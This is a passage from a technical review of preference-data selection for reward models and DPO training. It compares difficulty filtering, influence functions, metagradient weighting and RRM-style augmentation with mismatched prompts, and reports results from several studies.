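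Qi and colleagues' method resembles the total-gap control missing from the experiments of Mao and colleagues. It roughly matched training on all the data, whereas Mao and colleagues' algorithm beat training on all the data by 9 or 10 points. The prompt-free gap may not explain this difference, because the experiments differed in other ways too. Qi and colleagues chose their pairs once, before training, and discarded 90% of them. Their ordinary reward model also had less room for improvement, since it scored 70% with SHP, against 63% for the Llama model of Mao and colleagues.

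### Evidence that hard pairs harm

Gao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest held-out loss and trains on it from easy to hard. Including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

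Selective DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% with Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% with Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO scores from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gain. They acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses.

They also tested whether wrong labels caused the drop in performance. After sorting the pairs by difficulty, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, but performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This rules out most of the hard labels being wrong, but not a substantial minority, because if a quarter were wrong, reversing them all would make three quarters wrong.

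*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping pairs with large gaps under two scores, one from a public reward model and one from a small policy trained with DPO. A pair with a low gap on either score loses priority. To test each score separately, Deng and colleagues selected the 2,000 pairs with the most positive gaps, 2,000 with gaps near zero, and the 2,000 with the most negative gaps. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table shows win rates in percent. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

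| Pairs selected | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Implicit gap, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit gap, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit gap, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Reward model's gap, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward model's gap, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Reward model's gap, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
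| Both scores combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on pairs with gaps near zero worked slightly worse than training on random pairs, and the pairs with the most negative gaps did much more harm. Large positive gaps usually helped, but on TL;DR the pairs with the most positive implicit gaps did worse than random ones.

When Deng and colleagues trained on the negative pairs alone, the loss fell about as fast as it did on the most positive pairs. A consistent set of reversed preferences is easy to fit, so "hard" here means that a pair disagrees with the scoring model, not that it is difficult to learn.

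In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure difficulty in yet another way, by subtracting the rejected response's UltraFeedback rating from the chosen one's. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, performance fell as the rating gap shrank.

They still use the difficult pairs, though. After running DPO on the easier ones, they fine-tune the policy to reproduce the chosen response in the 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. This beat ordinary DPO on three benchmarks. It shows that the chosen responses in close pairs are worth imitating, but it is weak evidence that the preference labels contain useful signal, because the fine-tuning never uses the rejected response. The method also can't be applied directly to a reward model, which has to learn from comparing the two responses.

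### Why the results conflict

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and a model scores the truly better response higher 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 pairs, the model gives negative gaps to 90 of the 100 mislabelled pairs and 90 of the 900 correctly labelled ones, so half the pairs with negative gaps are mislabelled. If only 2% of the labels were wrong, about 16% of the pairs with negative gaps would be mislabelled. A selection rule that works on a clean dataset could therefore fail on a noisy one.

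This calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as independent, but they probably overlap. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that annotators disagree more when prompts are complex or ambiguous. A model may also misjudge these prompts, and their details may decide the label. A noise filter could therefore also remove many prompt-dependent pairs.

Deng and colleagues argue that label errors push a reward model's parameters towards zero, because fitting contradictory labels makes all of the model's predictions less confident. Pairs with large gaps are less likely to be mislabelled, so selecting them moves the parameters back away from zero.

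The theory of active learning, in which a learner chooses which pairs to have labelled, favours near ties instead. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how to find the right winner of every pair with as few labels as possible. Their method concentrates on pairs whose estimated gap could still be positive or negative. But they assume that the reward model has the right form and that the learner can request more labels for a doubtful pair. In most public datasets, each pair has one fixed label, so the learner can't correct a mistake on a near tie by requesting more.

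The size of the selection may explain why Qi and colleagues and Deng and colleagues got opposite results when they selected the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest implicit gaps. One group kept about 6,000 pairs and the other 2,000, or roughly the lowest 3%. The most extreme pairs may be the worst. On SHP, Qi and colleagues scored 70.6% with the hardest 10% but only 62.8% with the hardest 5%. The smaller selection still contained about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data seems unlikely to explain the drop.

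Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs harm training when they exceed a model's ability. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, adding the easiest pairs first. Performance peaked at about 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. The later peaks for larger models support their argument, although larger models may also tolerate wrong labels better.

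Capacity can't fully explain this. Qi and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs that were hardest for a larger model, and it still outperformed one trained on randomly selected pairs. Perhaps recognising the better response takes less capacity than learning to write it.

Deng and colleagues found that implicit reward gaps from models with one and three billion parameters agreed closely but were only weakly related to a separate reward model's gaps. Gao and colleagues found that neither a reward model's gap nor GPT-4's ratings differed much between pairs with low and high held-out loss. The pairs Pang and colleagues call difficult are therefore probably not the ones Gao and colleagues remove.

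The scoring model's training data also affects what a negative gap means. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 pairs from the dataset they were filtering, so a negative gap suggests that a pair goes against that dataset's usual preferences. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other data, so a negative gap might instead reflect a preference that a model could learn from the dataset. Qi and colleagues got similar RewardBench scores, between 74.9% and 75.9%, with scoring models from three families, but all three were trained on other data.

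Hard pairs could well be more useful for training reward models than for training policies. Most of the evidence against them comes from DPO, which can make both responses in a pair less likely when they are very similar, a problem called likelihood displacement. A separate reward model doesn't have this problem because it doesn't generate text. Gao and colleagues say that their principle may not carry over to RLHF with a separate reward model.

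### Did anyone measure prompt dependence?

None of these studies measured how much a pair's label depends on its prompt. They didn't train a second model without the prompts or recompute the gaps with other prompts. *DynaCF* (2026) measures what causes a reward gap, but it keeps the prompt fixed and rewrites the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, length or tone. The change in the gap shows how much the reward model relies on these surface features.

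Deng and colleagues came closest to testing this with a baseline called IFD (instruction-following difficulty), which compares how well a language model predicts a response with and without its prompt. They selected pairs by the difference in IFD between the two responses. Pairs with the most positive differences produced win rates of 1.8% on TL;DR, 11.3% on HH-RLHF and 72.1% on UltraFeedback, all below those from random selection. Like the reconstruction score of Lu and colleagues, IFD measures how closely each response is tied to the prompt, not whether the prompt decides the label.

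There is some indirect evidence that removing hard pairs also removes prompt-dependent ones. Gao and colleagues tested their policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO with the easiest half of the data. Keeping 60% of the data raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the missing mathematical pairs and partly to answers in the wrong format. The other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower than with ordinary DPO.

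A direct test would give every pair a difficulty score and a prompt score, then train separate reward models on the hard pairs that depend on the prompt and those that don't. If the model trained on the prompt-dependent pairs did better on benchmarks such as RMGAP, developers could keep those pairs and treat the other hard pairs with more suspicion.

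## Can influence methods find the pairs that teach a model to use the prompt?

Influence methods can in principle find the preference pairs that teach a model to use the prompt, but no published study seems to have tried this. The difficulty scores in the last section depend only on how well a model predicts a pair's own label. Influence methods estimate how training on one pair changes some other quantity, usually the loss on a separate validation set. Whether a pair counts as helpful therefore depends on what the validation set tests.

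### Deriving the formula

Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss $L$ over $n$ pairs. Now give pair $i$, whose own loss is $\ell_i$, a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and train to the new minimum $\theta(\varepsilon)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives

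$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. It describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters move. By the chain rule, the influence of pair $i$ on any differentiable quantity $f$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(i) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

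If $f$ is the validation loss, a pair with positive influence is harmful, because giving it more weight would raise that loss. Removing the pair corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in validation loss is $-\mathcal{I}_f(i)/n$. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula in this form to reward models.

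For a preference pair, $\nabla \ell_i$ includes the gradient multiplier $1-\sigma(\Delta_i)$, so a pair that the model already predicts with a gap of 3 will have little influence, even if it illustrates the use of a prompt well. The score measures what the finished model would still learn from the pair, rather than what the model learned from it earlier.

### What the Hessian adds

A toy reward model has two parameters: the points a response gains per unit of length and the points it gains per unit of suitability to the prompt. In the training data, 80% of pairs differ by one unit in length alone and 8% differ by one unit in suitability alone. When the reward gaps between paired responses are near zero, the loss on each of these pairs has a curvature of 0.25 in the parameter for the feature that differs. The average loss therefore has a curvature of 0.20 in the length parameter and 0.02 in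 the suitability parameter.

The table shows the influence of one training pair of each kind on a validation pair whose chosen response is longer and more suitable. A negative number means the training pair helps. The damping $\lambda$ is a constant that practitioners add to the curvature to keep the calculation stable.

| Treatment of curvature | Length pair | Suitability pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | −1.25 | −12.5 |
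| Damping of 0.01 | −1.19 | −8.3 |
| Damping of 1 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Curvature ignored | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Gradient similarity, shown in the last row, replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, so its score is the negative dot product of the training and validation gradients. It gives the two pairs the same score because both push the model in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The full formula gives the suitability pair ten times the score of the other pair. Few other pairs constrain the parameter that the suitability pair affects, so giving this pair a little extra weight moves that parameter a long way.

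This correction could help if prompt-dependent pairs are rare in a dataset. But it magnifies anything rare, including mistakes that no other pair resembles, and heavy damping removes most of the effect.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the problem by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter trains about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The influence calculation then covers only the adapter's parameters.

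Even a million adapter parameters would give a Hessian with a trillion entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids building it by solving the equation

$$(H + \lambda I)\,v = \nabla f$$

for the vector $v$. It starts from a guess of zero and moves along one direction until the error stops falling. It then picks a new direction that does not undo the progress already made. Each step needs only the product of $H$ with a single vector, which two rounds of backpropagation can supply. Once $v$ is known, the influence of every training pair is $-v^{\top}\nabla\ell_i$, which takes one gradient per pair.

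Min and colleagues reduce the computation with DataInf, an approximation that replaces the inverse Hessian with dot products between gradients. They also compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression.

All these methods rest on a derivation whose assumptions neural networks don't satisfy. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that networks rarely reach a true minimum and that their loss often curves downwards in some directions. Damping and similar repairs make the inverse exist but change what the score estimates. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the usual repaired version estimates the effect of giving an example extra weight while the model stays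 close to its current parameters. That may be more useful to someone adjusting a trained reward model, but it is not the effect of removing a pair and retraining from scratch, which can only be checked by retraining.

### A pruning test without the prompts

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested pruning by retraining the model. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from TL;DR, using LoRA with about 1.2 million trainable parameters. They then computed each training pair's influence on 100 validation pairs, using conjugate gradients with a damping of 0.01, and averaged the results. Finally, they removed the pairs with the most harmful averages and trained again from the original checkpoint.

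Removing the worst 10% of pairs raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over training on the full set, the best result at any level of pruning. The gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. Removing the worst 15% gave about the same accuracy as the full set.

Gradient similarity did no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence rated most helpful left it at roughly 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves steeply, so ignoring curvature, as gradient similarity does, matters more for them. But they also found that the two methods agreed strongly about which pairs were worst,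 which counts against this explanation. It is hard to see why removing largely the same pairs would help in one case and not in the other, so the difference may be noise.

The study can't show anything about use of the prompt, because Fein and Aranguiz-Dias discarded the original posts to save compute. Their reward model received only the two summaries. It could learn that annotators like fluent or detailed summaries, but it couldn't check a summary against the post.

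This also affects which pairs look harmful. Suppose annotators rejected a fluent summary because it misreported the post. Without the post, that label contradicts the usual preference for fluency, so training on the pair would probably raise the validation loss. A filter that removes harmful-looking pairs could therefore remove those whose labels depend most on the prompt.

### The validation set decides what is helpful

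Min and colleagues provide the best evidence that changing the validation set changes which pairs influence methods find. They took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and made two biased versions. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response in one, and 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response, meaning the one that flattered or agreed with the user, in the other. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and looked for the altered pairs using validation sets selected to oppose each bias. The set for length contained 2,629 pairs whose chosen responses were helpful and short, and the set for sycophancy contained 171 pairs whose chosen responses were helpful and objective.

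They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered pair scores as more harmful than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while other scores, such as the model's own uncertainty, reached about 0.6. The sycophancy result is more relevant to prompt use, since whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said.

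The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs it ranked most harmful in the original HH-RLHF data to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. This test again used the validation set that favoured short answers.

As few as 50 validation pairs were enough for accurate detection, so a developer could write or check them by hand. But the pairs have to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took them from HelpSteer2 instead, the AUC fell to 0.620.

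### Aiming influence at the prompt

An ordinary validation set gives credit for response-only cues, as the toy example shows. A validation set aimed at the prompt should make those cues useless. Take two responses, $A$ and $B$, and two prompts. $A$ is better under prompt $x$ and $B$ is better under prompt $x'$. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the score of $A$ minus the score of $B$ under $x$. The loss on this reversal is

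$$f_{\text{rev}} = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta(x)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\Delta(x')\big)$$

A stronger preference for length would help on one prompt and hurt on the other. If the model starts with no overall preference between $A$ and $B$, these effects cancel, and a training pair that teaches only length has zero influence. If the model already favours the longer response too much, the same pair counts as harmful.

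The reversal set of Pitis and colleagues has over 20,000 items of this form, some of which could serve as validation pairs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, so they may differ enough from ordinary training data to cause the drop in accuracy that Min and colleagues saw with HelpSteer2. Anyone building a new set also has to check that the preference reverses. *Using Context Is Not Enough* keeps a changed example only if the dataset's rules imply the opposite preference.

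Another possible target is the difference between the reward gaps under the true prompt and a swapped one:

$$f_{\text{swap}} = \Delta(x) - \Delta(x')$$

The prompt-free gap is the same in both terms, so it cancels completely. The influence of training pair $i$ on this difference is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{swap}}(i) = \big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\,\big[\nabla\Delta(x) - \nabla\Delta(x')\big]^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\Delta_i$$

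Here a positive score is good, because it means that extra weight on the pair would widen the difference. In the toy model, suppose $A$ is one unit longer than $B$, one unit more suitable under $x$, and one unit less suitable under $x'$. The length pair then scores 0. The suitability pair scores 1 if we ignore curvature and 50 if we use the full Hessian.

Both targets are constructed from the definitions above, and neither has been tested on preference pairs. The swapped-prompt target is easier to use because it doesn't need labels for the responses under $x'$, but it is also easier for a model to meet without using the prompt correctly. A model with gaps of −1 under $x$ and −5 under $x'$ has a difference of 4, yet it still picks the wrong response under $x$. The difference also grows when a model reacts to irrelevant wording. The reversal loss avoids the first problem, and adding paraphrased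 prompts to the validation set would help with the second.

Sindlinger and colleagues provide the closest precedent. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature or one fact, and ranked training text by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. They checked the rankings on GPT-2-type models by retraining without the text that contained the feature or fact. The highly ranked text was relevant on average but did not always contain the feature or fact. A developer using the prompt targets should expect similar misses, and could measure them by planting some known prompt-dependent pairs in the training data.

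Validation pairs should also cover many topics. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn that influence on a single test example tends to pick out training examples with similar wording. If that example is a reversal about Canberra and Wellington, the method might select other pairs about capital cities, whether or not they teach the model to use the prompt.

*PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also builds its target from a good and a bad response to the same query, but it gives most weight to cases where the model already leans towards the good one, which is the reverse of how a Bradley-Terry validation loss weights them. Its tests cover supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates single responses, so it is unclear which weighting would suit a reward model that neglects its prompts.

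Scores on either prompt target are better suited to deciding which pairs deserve more weight than to deciding which to remove, because a pair with a low score can still be useful. The kettle pair teaches a model to reject abusive gibberish, but it would probably score near zero because both responses in a reversal item are coherent.

### Influence and DPO

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that the pairs with the best influence scores are not the best to train on. They scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by gradient similarity to 3,000 validation pairs, split the scored pairs into three equal groups, and continued DPO training on each group with two small models.

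Training on the least helpful group raised the loss on held-out pairs. Training on the most helpful group lowered the held-out loss and then raised it, even as the average implicit reward gap kept growing, because training widened the gaps of a few pairs at the expense of many others. Only the middle group gave a steady improvement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that validation labels are too subjective to make the extreme scores trustworthy.

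Exact scoring of those 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so they looked for substitutes. One is the implicit reward gap from the last section. The other trains a second copy of the model on the validation set and subtracts its loss on each pair from the original model's loss. Computing both took about 5 minutes. Keeping the pairs in the middle range of both scores gave the following win rates against the model before DPO, in percent:

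| Pairs used | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B, UltraFeedback | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6 | 78.4 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 74.8 | 75.9 | 61.5 | 64.1 |
| Best 64% by a reward model | 82.7 | 83.8 | 64.2 | 69.4 |
| Middle range of both scores, 64% | 84.0 | 87.1 | 67.3 | 71.5 |

The gains over random selection are large, but the validation pairs also came from UltraFeedback, so selecting with them favors general quality as much as use of the prompt. A developer could easily adapt the loss-difference score to target use of the prompt by training the second copy on reversal pairs and looking for training pairs whose loss falls as a result. This is also untested.

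Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, similarly look for pairs whose DPO update raises a score for how well responses suit a particular user. To avoid computing gradients, they assume that the gradients of different responses are unrelated and about equally large. Their selection rule then reduces to the difference between the two responses' scores, adjusted for how likely the policy is to write each one and how confident it already is. This takes little compute, but it estimates the benefit only for the prompt that the pair came from. Finding pairs that teach a model to use other prompts requires comparing gradients, which this shortcut avoids.

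Influence scores may have to be recomputed for each model family. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, pruned a set of worked mathematics solutions using influence scores from Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.2% to 81.1% when they fine-tuned that model on the remaining solutions. The same selection gave no consistent benefit with a Qwen model. Each result comes from a single training run.

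### Learning the weights directly

Influence predicts the effect of one small change in a pair's weight. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, instead adjust all the pairs' weights repeatedly to lower the loss on a target set. They start every weight at 1, train the reward model for a number of steps, and differentiate the target loss with respect to each weight through all of those steps. The resulting metagradient shows which weights to raise or lower. Unlike the influence formula, it doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum.

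In their main experiment, they trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 human preferences from Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena. The target set had 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, and the test set had another 6,796. For comparison, they used three existing methods (TracIn, TRAK and an approximate influence function) to rank the training pairs, and kept only the top share. TracIn adds up gradient similarity over several checkpoints, while TRAK compresses the gradients and corrects for curvature. They trained every model for the same number of steps.

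| Method | Test loss, keeping 10% | Test loss, keeping 90% | Shorter response chosen, in the 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% |

Training with the learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, about 15% below ordinary training. A model that gave both responses equal probability would have a loss of 0.693, so ordinary training had taught the model little that carried over to this target. The learned weights also beat the best selection method on three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033.

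When only 10% of the pairs were kept, all three selection methods led to losses far worse than guessing. The last column suggests one reason. The chosen response was the shorter one in 40.3% of pairs in the full dataset, but in twice that share of the pairs TracIn selected. A reward model trained on those pairs could have learned to favour short answers with great confidence. Driss and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the skew caused the losses. Still, a method meant to find useful pairs had strengthened a cue that depends only on the response. TracIn, which ignores curvature, produced the largest skew, as we would expect from the toy example.

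A small target set can be enough. When Driss and colleagues had a fixed number of science, mathematics and coding pairs, using 250 as the target set and training on the rest always beat training on all of them. But overfitting is a risk. With a different target set, drawn from expert-level Arena prompts, the first few updates to the weights lowered the test loss and later ones raised it.

These results don't show whether prompt-dependent pairs received higher weights. Some use of the prompt may have helped on the mathematics pairs in the target, but giving more weight to pairs on technical subjects could also have lowered the loss.

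The target doesn't have to be a training loss, so the method suits the reversal loss or the swapped-prompt difference. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues chose weights so that the reward model would rank chatbots in the same order as human voters. The rank correlation rose from 0.541 to 0.625. Training the reward model directly on that ranking objective gave 0.325.

For large datasets, Driss and colleagues also learned a formula that computes each pair's weight from text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The formula worked on new pairs, and weights learned with the small model also improved models of up to seven billion parameters from the same Qwen family. But the formula only takes a weighted sum of the numbers for the prompt and the two responses, then passes the total through a fixed curve. It can favour mathematical prompts or terse answers, but it can't represent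 how well a particular answer fits a particular prompt. To find prompt-dependent pairs, a developer would need a separate weight for each pair or a formula that accounts for how the prompt and responses interact.

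## Does adding pairs or changing the loss work better than removing pairs?

Adding pairs or changing the loss probably works better than removing pairs, though few experiments compare them directly. Filters and weights, including the influence-based ones in the last section, can only select or reweight the pairs a dataset already has. If few of those labels depend on the prompt, a developer can add new pairs whose labels do. A developer can also keep every pair and change the loss to penalise the model for relying on the wrong cues.

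### Why the original pairs may not be enough

*RRM* introduced the method of the same name that earlier sections used as a baseline. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The prompt and both responses determine a contextual signal $S$, which measures how much better one response serves the prompt. The two responses alone determine an artifact $A$, such as a difference in length. $S$ affects the label, and the question is whether $A$ does too.

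"Artifact" has a broader meaning here than in the kettle and Moon examples. It covers everything about the responses that matters regardless of the prompt, including the coherence and civility that decided the kettle pair.

The paper proves that ordinary data can't always settle the question. Suppose the reward gap is a weighted sum of $S$ and $A$, and $S = A$ on every training pair. The models below then make identical predictions in training and differ only when a better response is also shorter.

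| Weight on $S$ | Weight on $A$ | Gap in training ($S=1$, $A=1$) | Gap on a new pair ($S=1$, $A=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

In this extreme case, no training pair separates the two cues, so filtering can't help and only new pairs can. But real cues are less tightly linked. In the data that *RRM* uses, the chosen response is longer in about 60% of pairs, so many pairs already contradict a preference for length. The proof shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

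### Pairs from mismatched prompts

RRM makes new pairs by shuffling the dataset twice, which gives each pair two random partners. Each prompt then has its own two responses and four from other prompts. Suppose the partners of the capitals pair are the kettle and Moon pairs. The prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" would produce pairs such as these:

| First response | Second response | Label |
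|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | The vinegar recipe | The first wins |
| Wellington. | The vinegar recipe | The first wins |
| The vinegar recipe | The abusive gibberish | Tie |

A response written for the prompt, even one that annotators rejected, always beats a response written for another prompt. Two responses written for other prompts always tie. Each original pair produces eight new pairs in which the on-topic response wins and six that tie.

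These additions make response-only cues useless. In the full set of on-topic wins, every response wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts. A model that ignored the prompt would have an average reward gap of zero on these pairs, so it could do no better than give every response the same score. The ties also discourage reliance on these cues, since they penalise any preference between two off-topic responses.

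The procedure produces 9.8 million additions from 700,000 original pairs, and many are too easy to teach the model much. *RRM* therefore trains an ordinary model first and runs it on a random half of the additions. It keeps an addition only if the model's predicted probability is off by at least 0.2. For example, it drops an addition if the model gives the on-topic response a 95% chance of winning, but keeps it if the chance is 75%. It keeps a tie if the model gives either response at least a 70% chance. The final training set has 2.4 million pairs, including the originals, so *RRM* keeps about a third of the additions it checks.

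Two of the six ties are swap tests, which pair both responses from one pair with another pair's prompt. The filter keeps those where the model still clearly prefers one response. It therefore targets strong preferences that don't depend on the prompt, but it can't distinguish a preference for bullet points from a preference against abuse.

### What RRM achieved

*RRM* tested the method on Gemma-2 models with nine and two billion parameters. Lu and colleagues later repeated the test with a tenth of the data. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, before and after adding the pairs.

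| Experiment | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 9B | 97.77 → 96.51 | 51.54 → 65.57 | 78.54 → 83.90 | 94.58 → 90.62 | 80.61 → 84.15 |
| Original, 2B | 96.49 → 97.21 | 42.54 → 49.01 | 72.70 → 72.71 | 72.30 → 70.08 | 71.01 → 72.25 |
| Repeat, 9B | 96.37 → 97.21 | 63.37 → 67.98 | 89.73 → 80.95 | 82.88 → 91.40 | 83.09 → 84.38 |
| Repeat, 2B | 97.77 → 96.37 | 54.82 → 57.24 | 83.24 → 68.92 | 66.18 → 79.52 | 75.50 → 75.51 |

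Chat Hard improved every time, but the other effects were inconsistent. In the original experiments, Reasoning fell and Safety rose or stayed level. When Lu and colleagues repeated them, Reasoning rose by 9 to 13 points and Safety fell by 9 to 14. The original model reads both responses together and can learn a tie as a 50% probability. Lu and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, which has no natural way to represent ties, so they penalised the squared reward gap instead. That change or the smaller dataset could explain the reversal.

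The policy results are stronger. *RRM* compared its reward model with an ordinary one and with ODIN, a method that separates length from the rest of the reward. These are the results on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates in percent and length in characters:

| Use | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
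| DPO | ODIN | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.52 | 57.62 | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.82 | 63.03 | 1,770 |

With DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points, and ODIN, which corrects only for length, raised it by 15. Much of RRM's gain may therefore also come from correcting for length. But RRM probably did more than shorten the answers, because it also raised the uncorrected win rate, which ODIN lowered.

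### Do mismatched pairs distort real preferences?

Mao and colleagues, whose method usually beat RRM in the comparisons described earlier, suspect that training on mismatched pairs disturbs preferences the model should keep. In principle, the new labels don't have to conflict with the old ones, because a model could judge quality among on-topic answers and treat all off-topic answers as equally bad.

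RRM's rule that an on-topic response beats one borrowed from another prompt can fail for refusals, because the same refusal can suit many prompts. Suppose a user asks how to make a weapon, and annotators preferred a refusal to instructions. RRM may pair those instructions with a refusal borrowed from another prompt and label the instructions the winner, although the refusal is the better answer. *RRM* acknowledges that unsafe responses can win and that a safe response can tie with an unsafe one. It suggests screening the new pairs with a safety model or written rules.

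Safety fell in the repeat experiments, which fits this explanation, although the nine-billion-parameter model in the original experiments improved on Safety. The objection is therefore plausible for safety data, but the evidence for it elsewhere is weak. Leaving out the ties barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 results, and the MT-Bench score rose only from 8.31 to 8.44.

It is also unclear whether off-topic responses teach a model anything beyond topic matching. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's wrong-prompt test showed that ordinary reward models already detect irrelevant responses well. The new pairs may help mainly by making length and formatting useless as cues. The gains on Chat Hard don't settle this, since either effect would raise scores there.

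A model probably learns more about the prompt from new pairs when both responses are sensible and the prompt determines which is better. Pitis and colleagues' reversal data has this form, and training on it improved a reward model's use of context. Such pairs take more work to make than shuffled ones, because someone has to write contexts that reverse the preference.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

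*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes another kind of new pair, in which the two responses answer different prompts and each is judged against its own. An annotator might have to decide whether "Canberra" answers the capitals question better than the vinegar recipe answers the kettle question. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because it only compares two rewards.

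The argument for these cross-prompt comparisons is that annotators make fewer labelling errors when the answers differ more in quality. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often close. If the true rewards of answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and an annotator picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(|\Delta|)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward, about 67.5% of the labels will be right. If the average reward also varies between prompts, with a variance of 3, the gaps between answers to different prompts are twice as large on average, and 77.8% of the labels for those pairs will be right.

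The extra accuracy in this example comes entirely from differences between prompts. Some prompts are easier to answer well, and a reward model can learn which ones they are. In the notation of the first section, the term $a(x)$ no longer cancels, so the model is trained partly to fit a term that best-of-N selection never uses.

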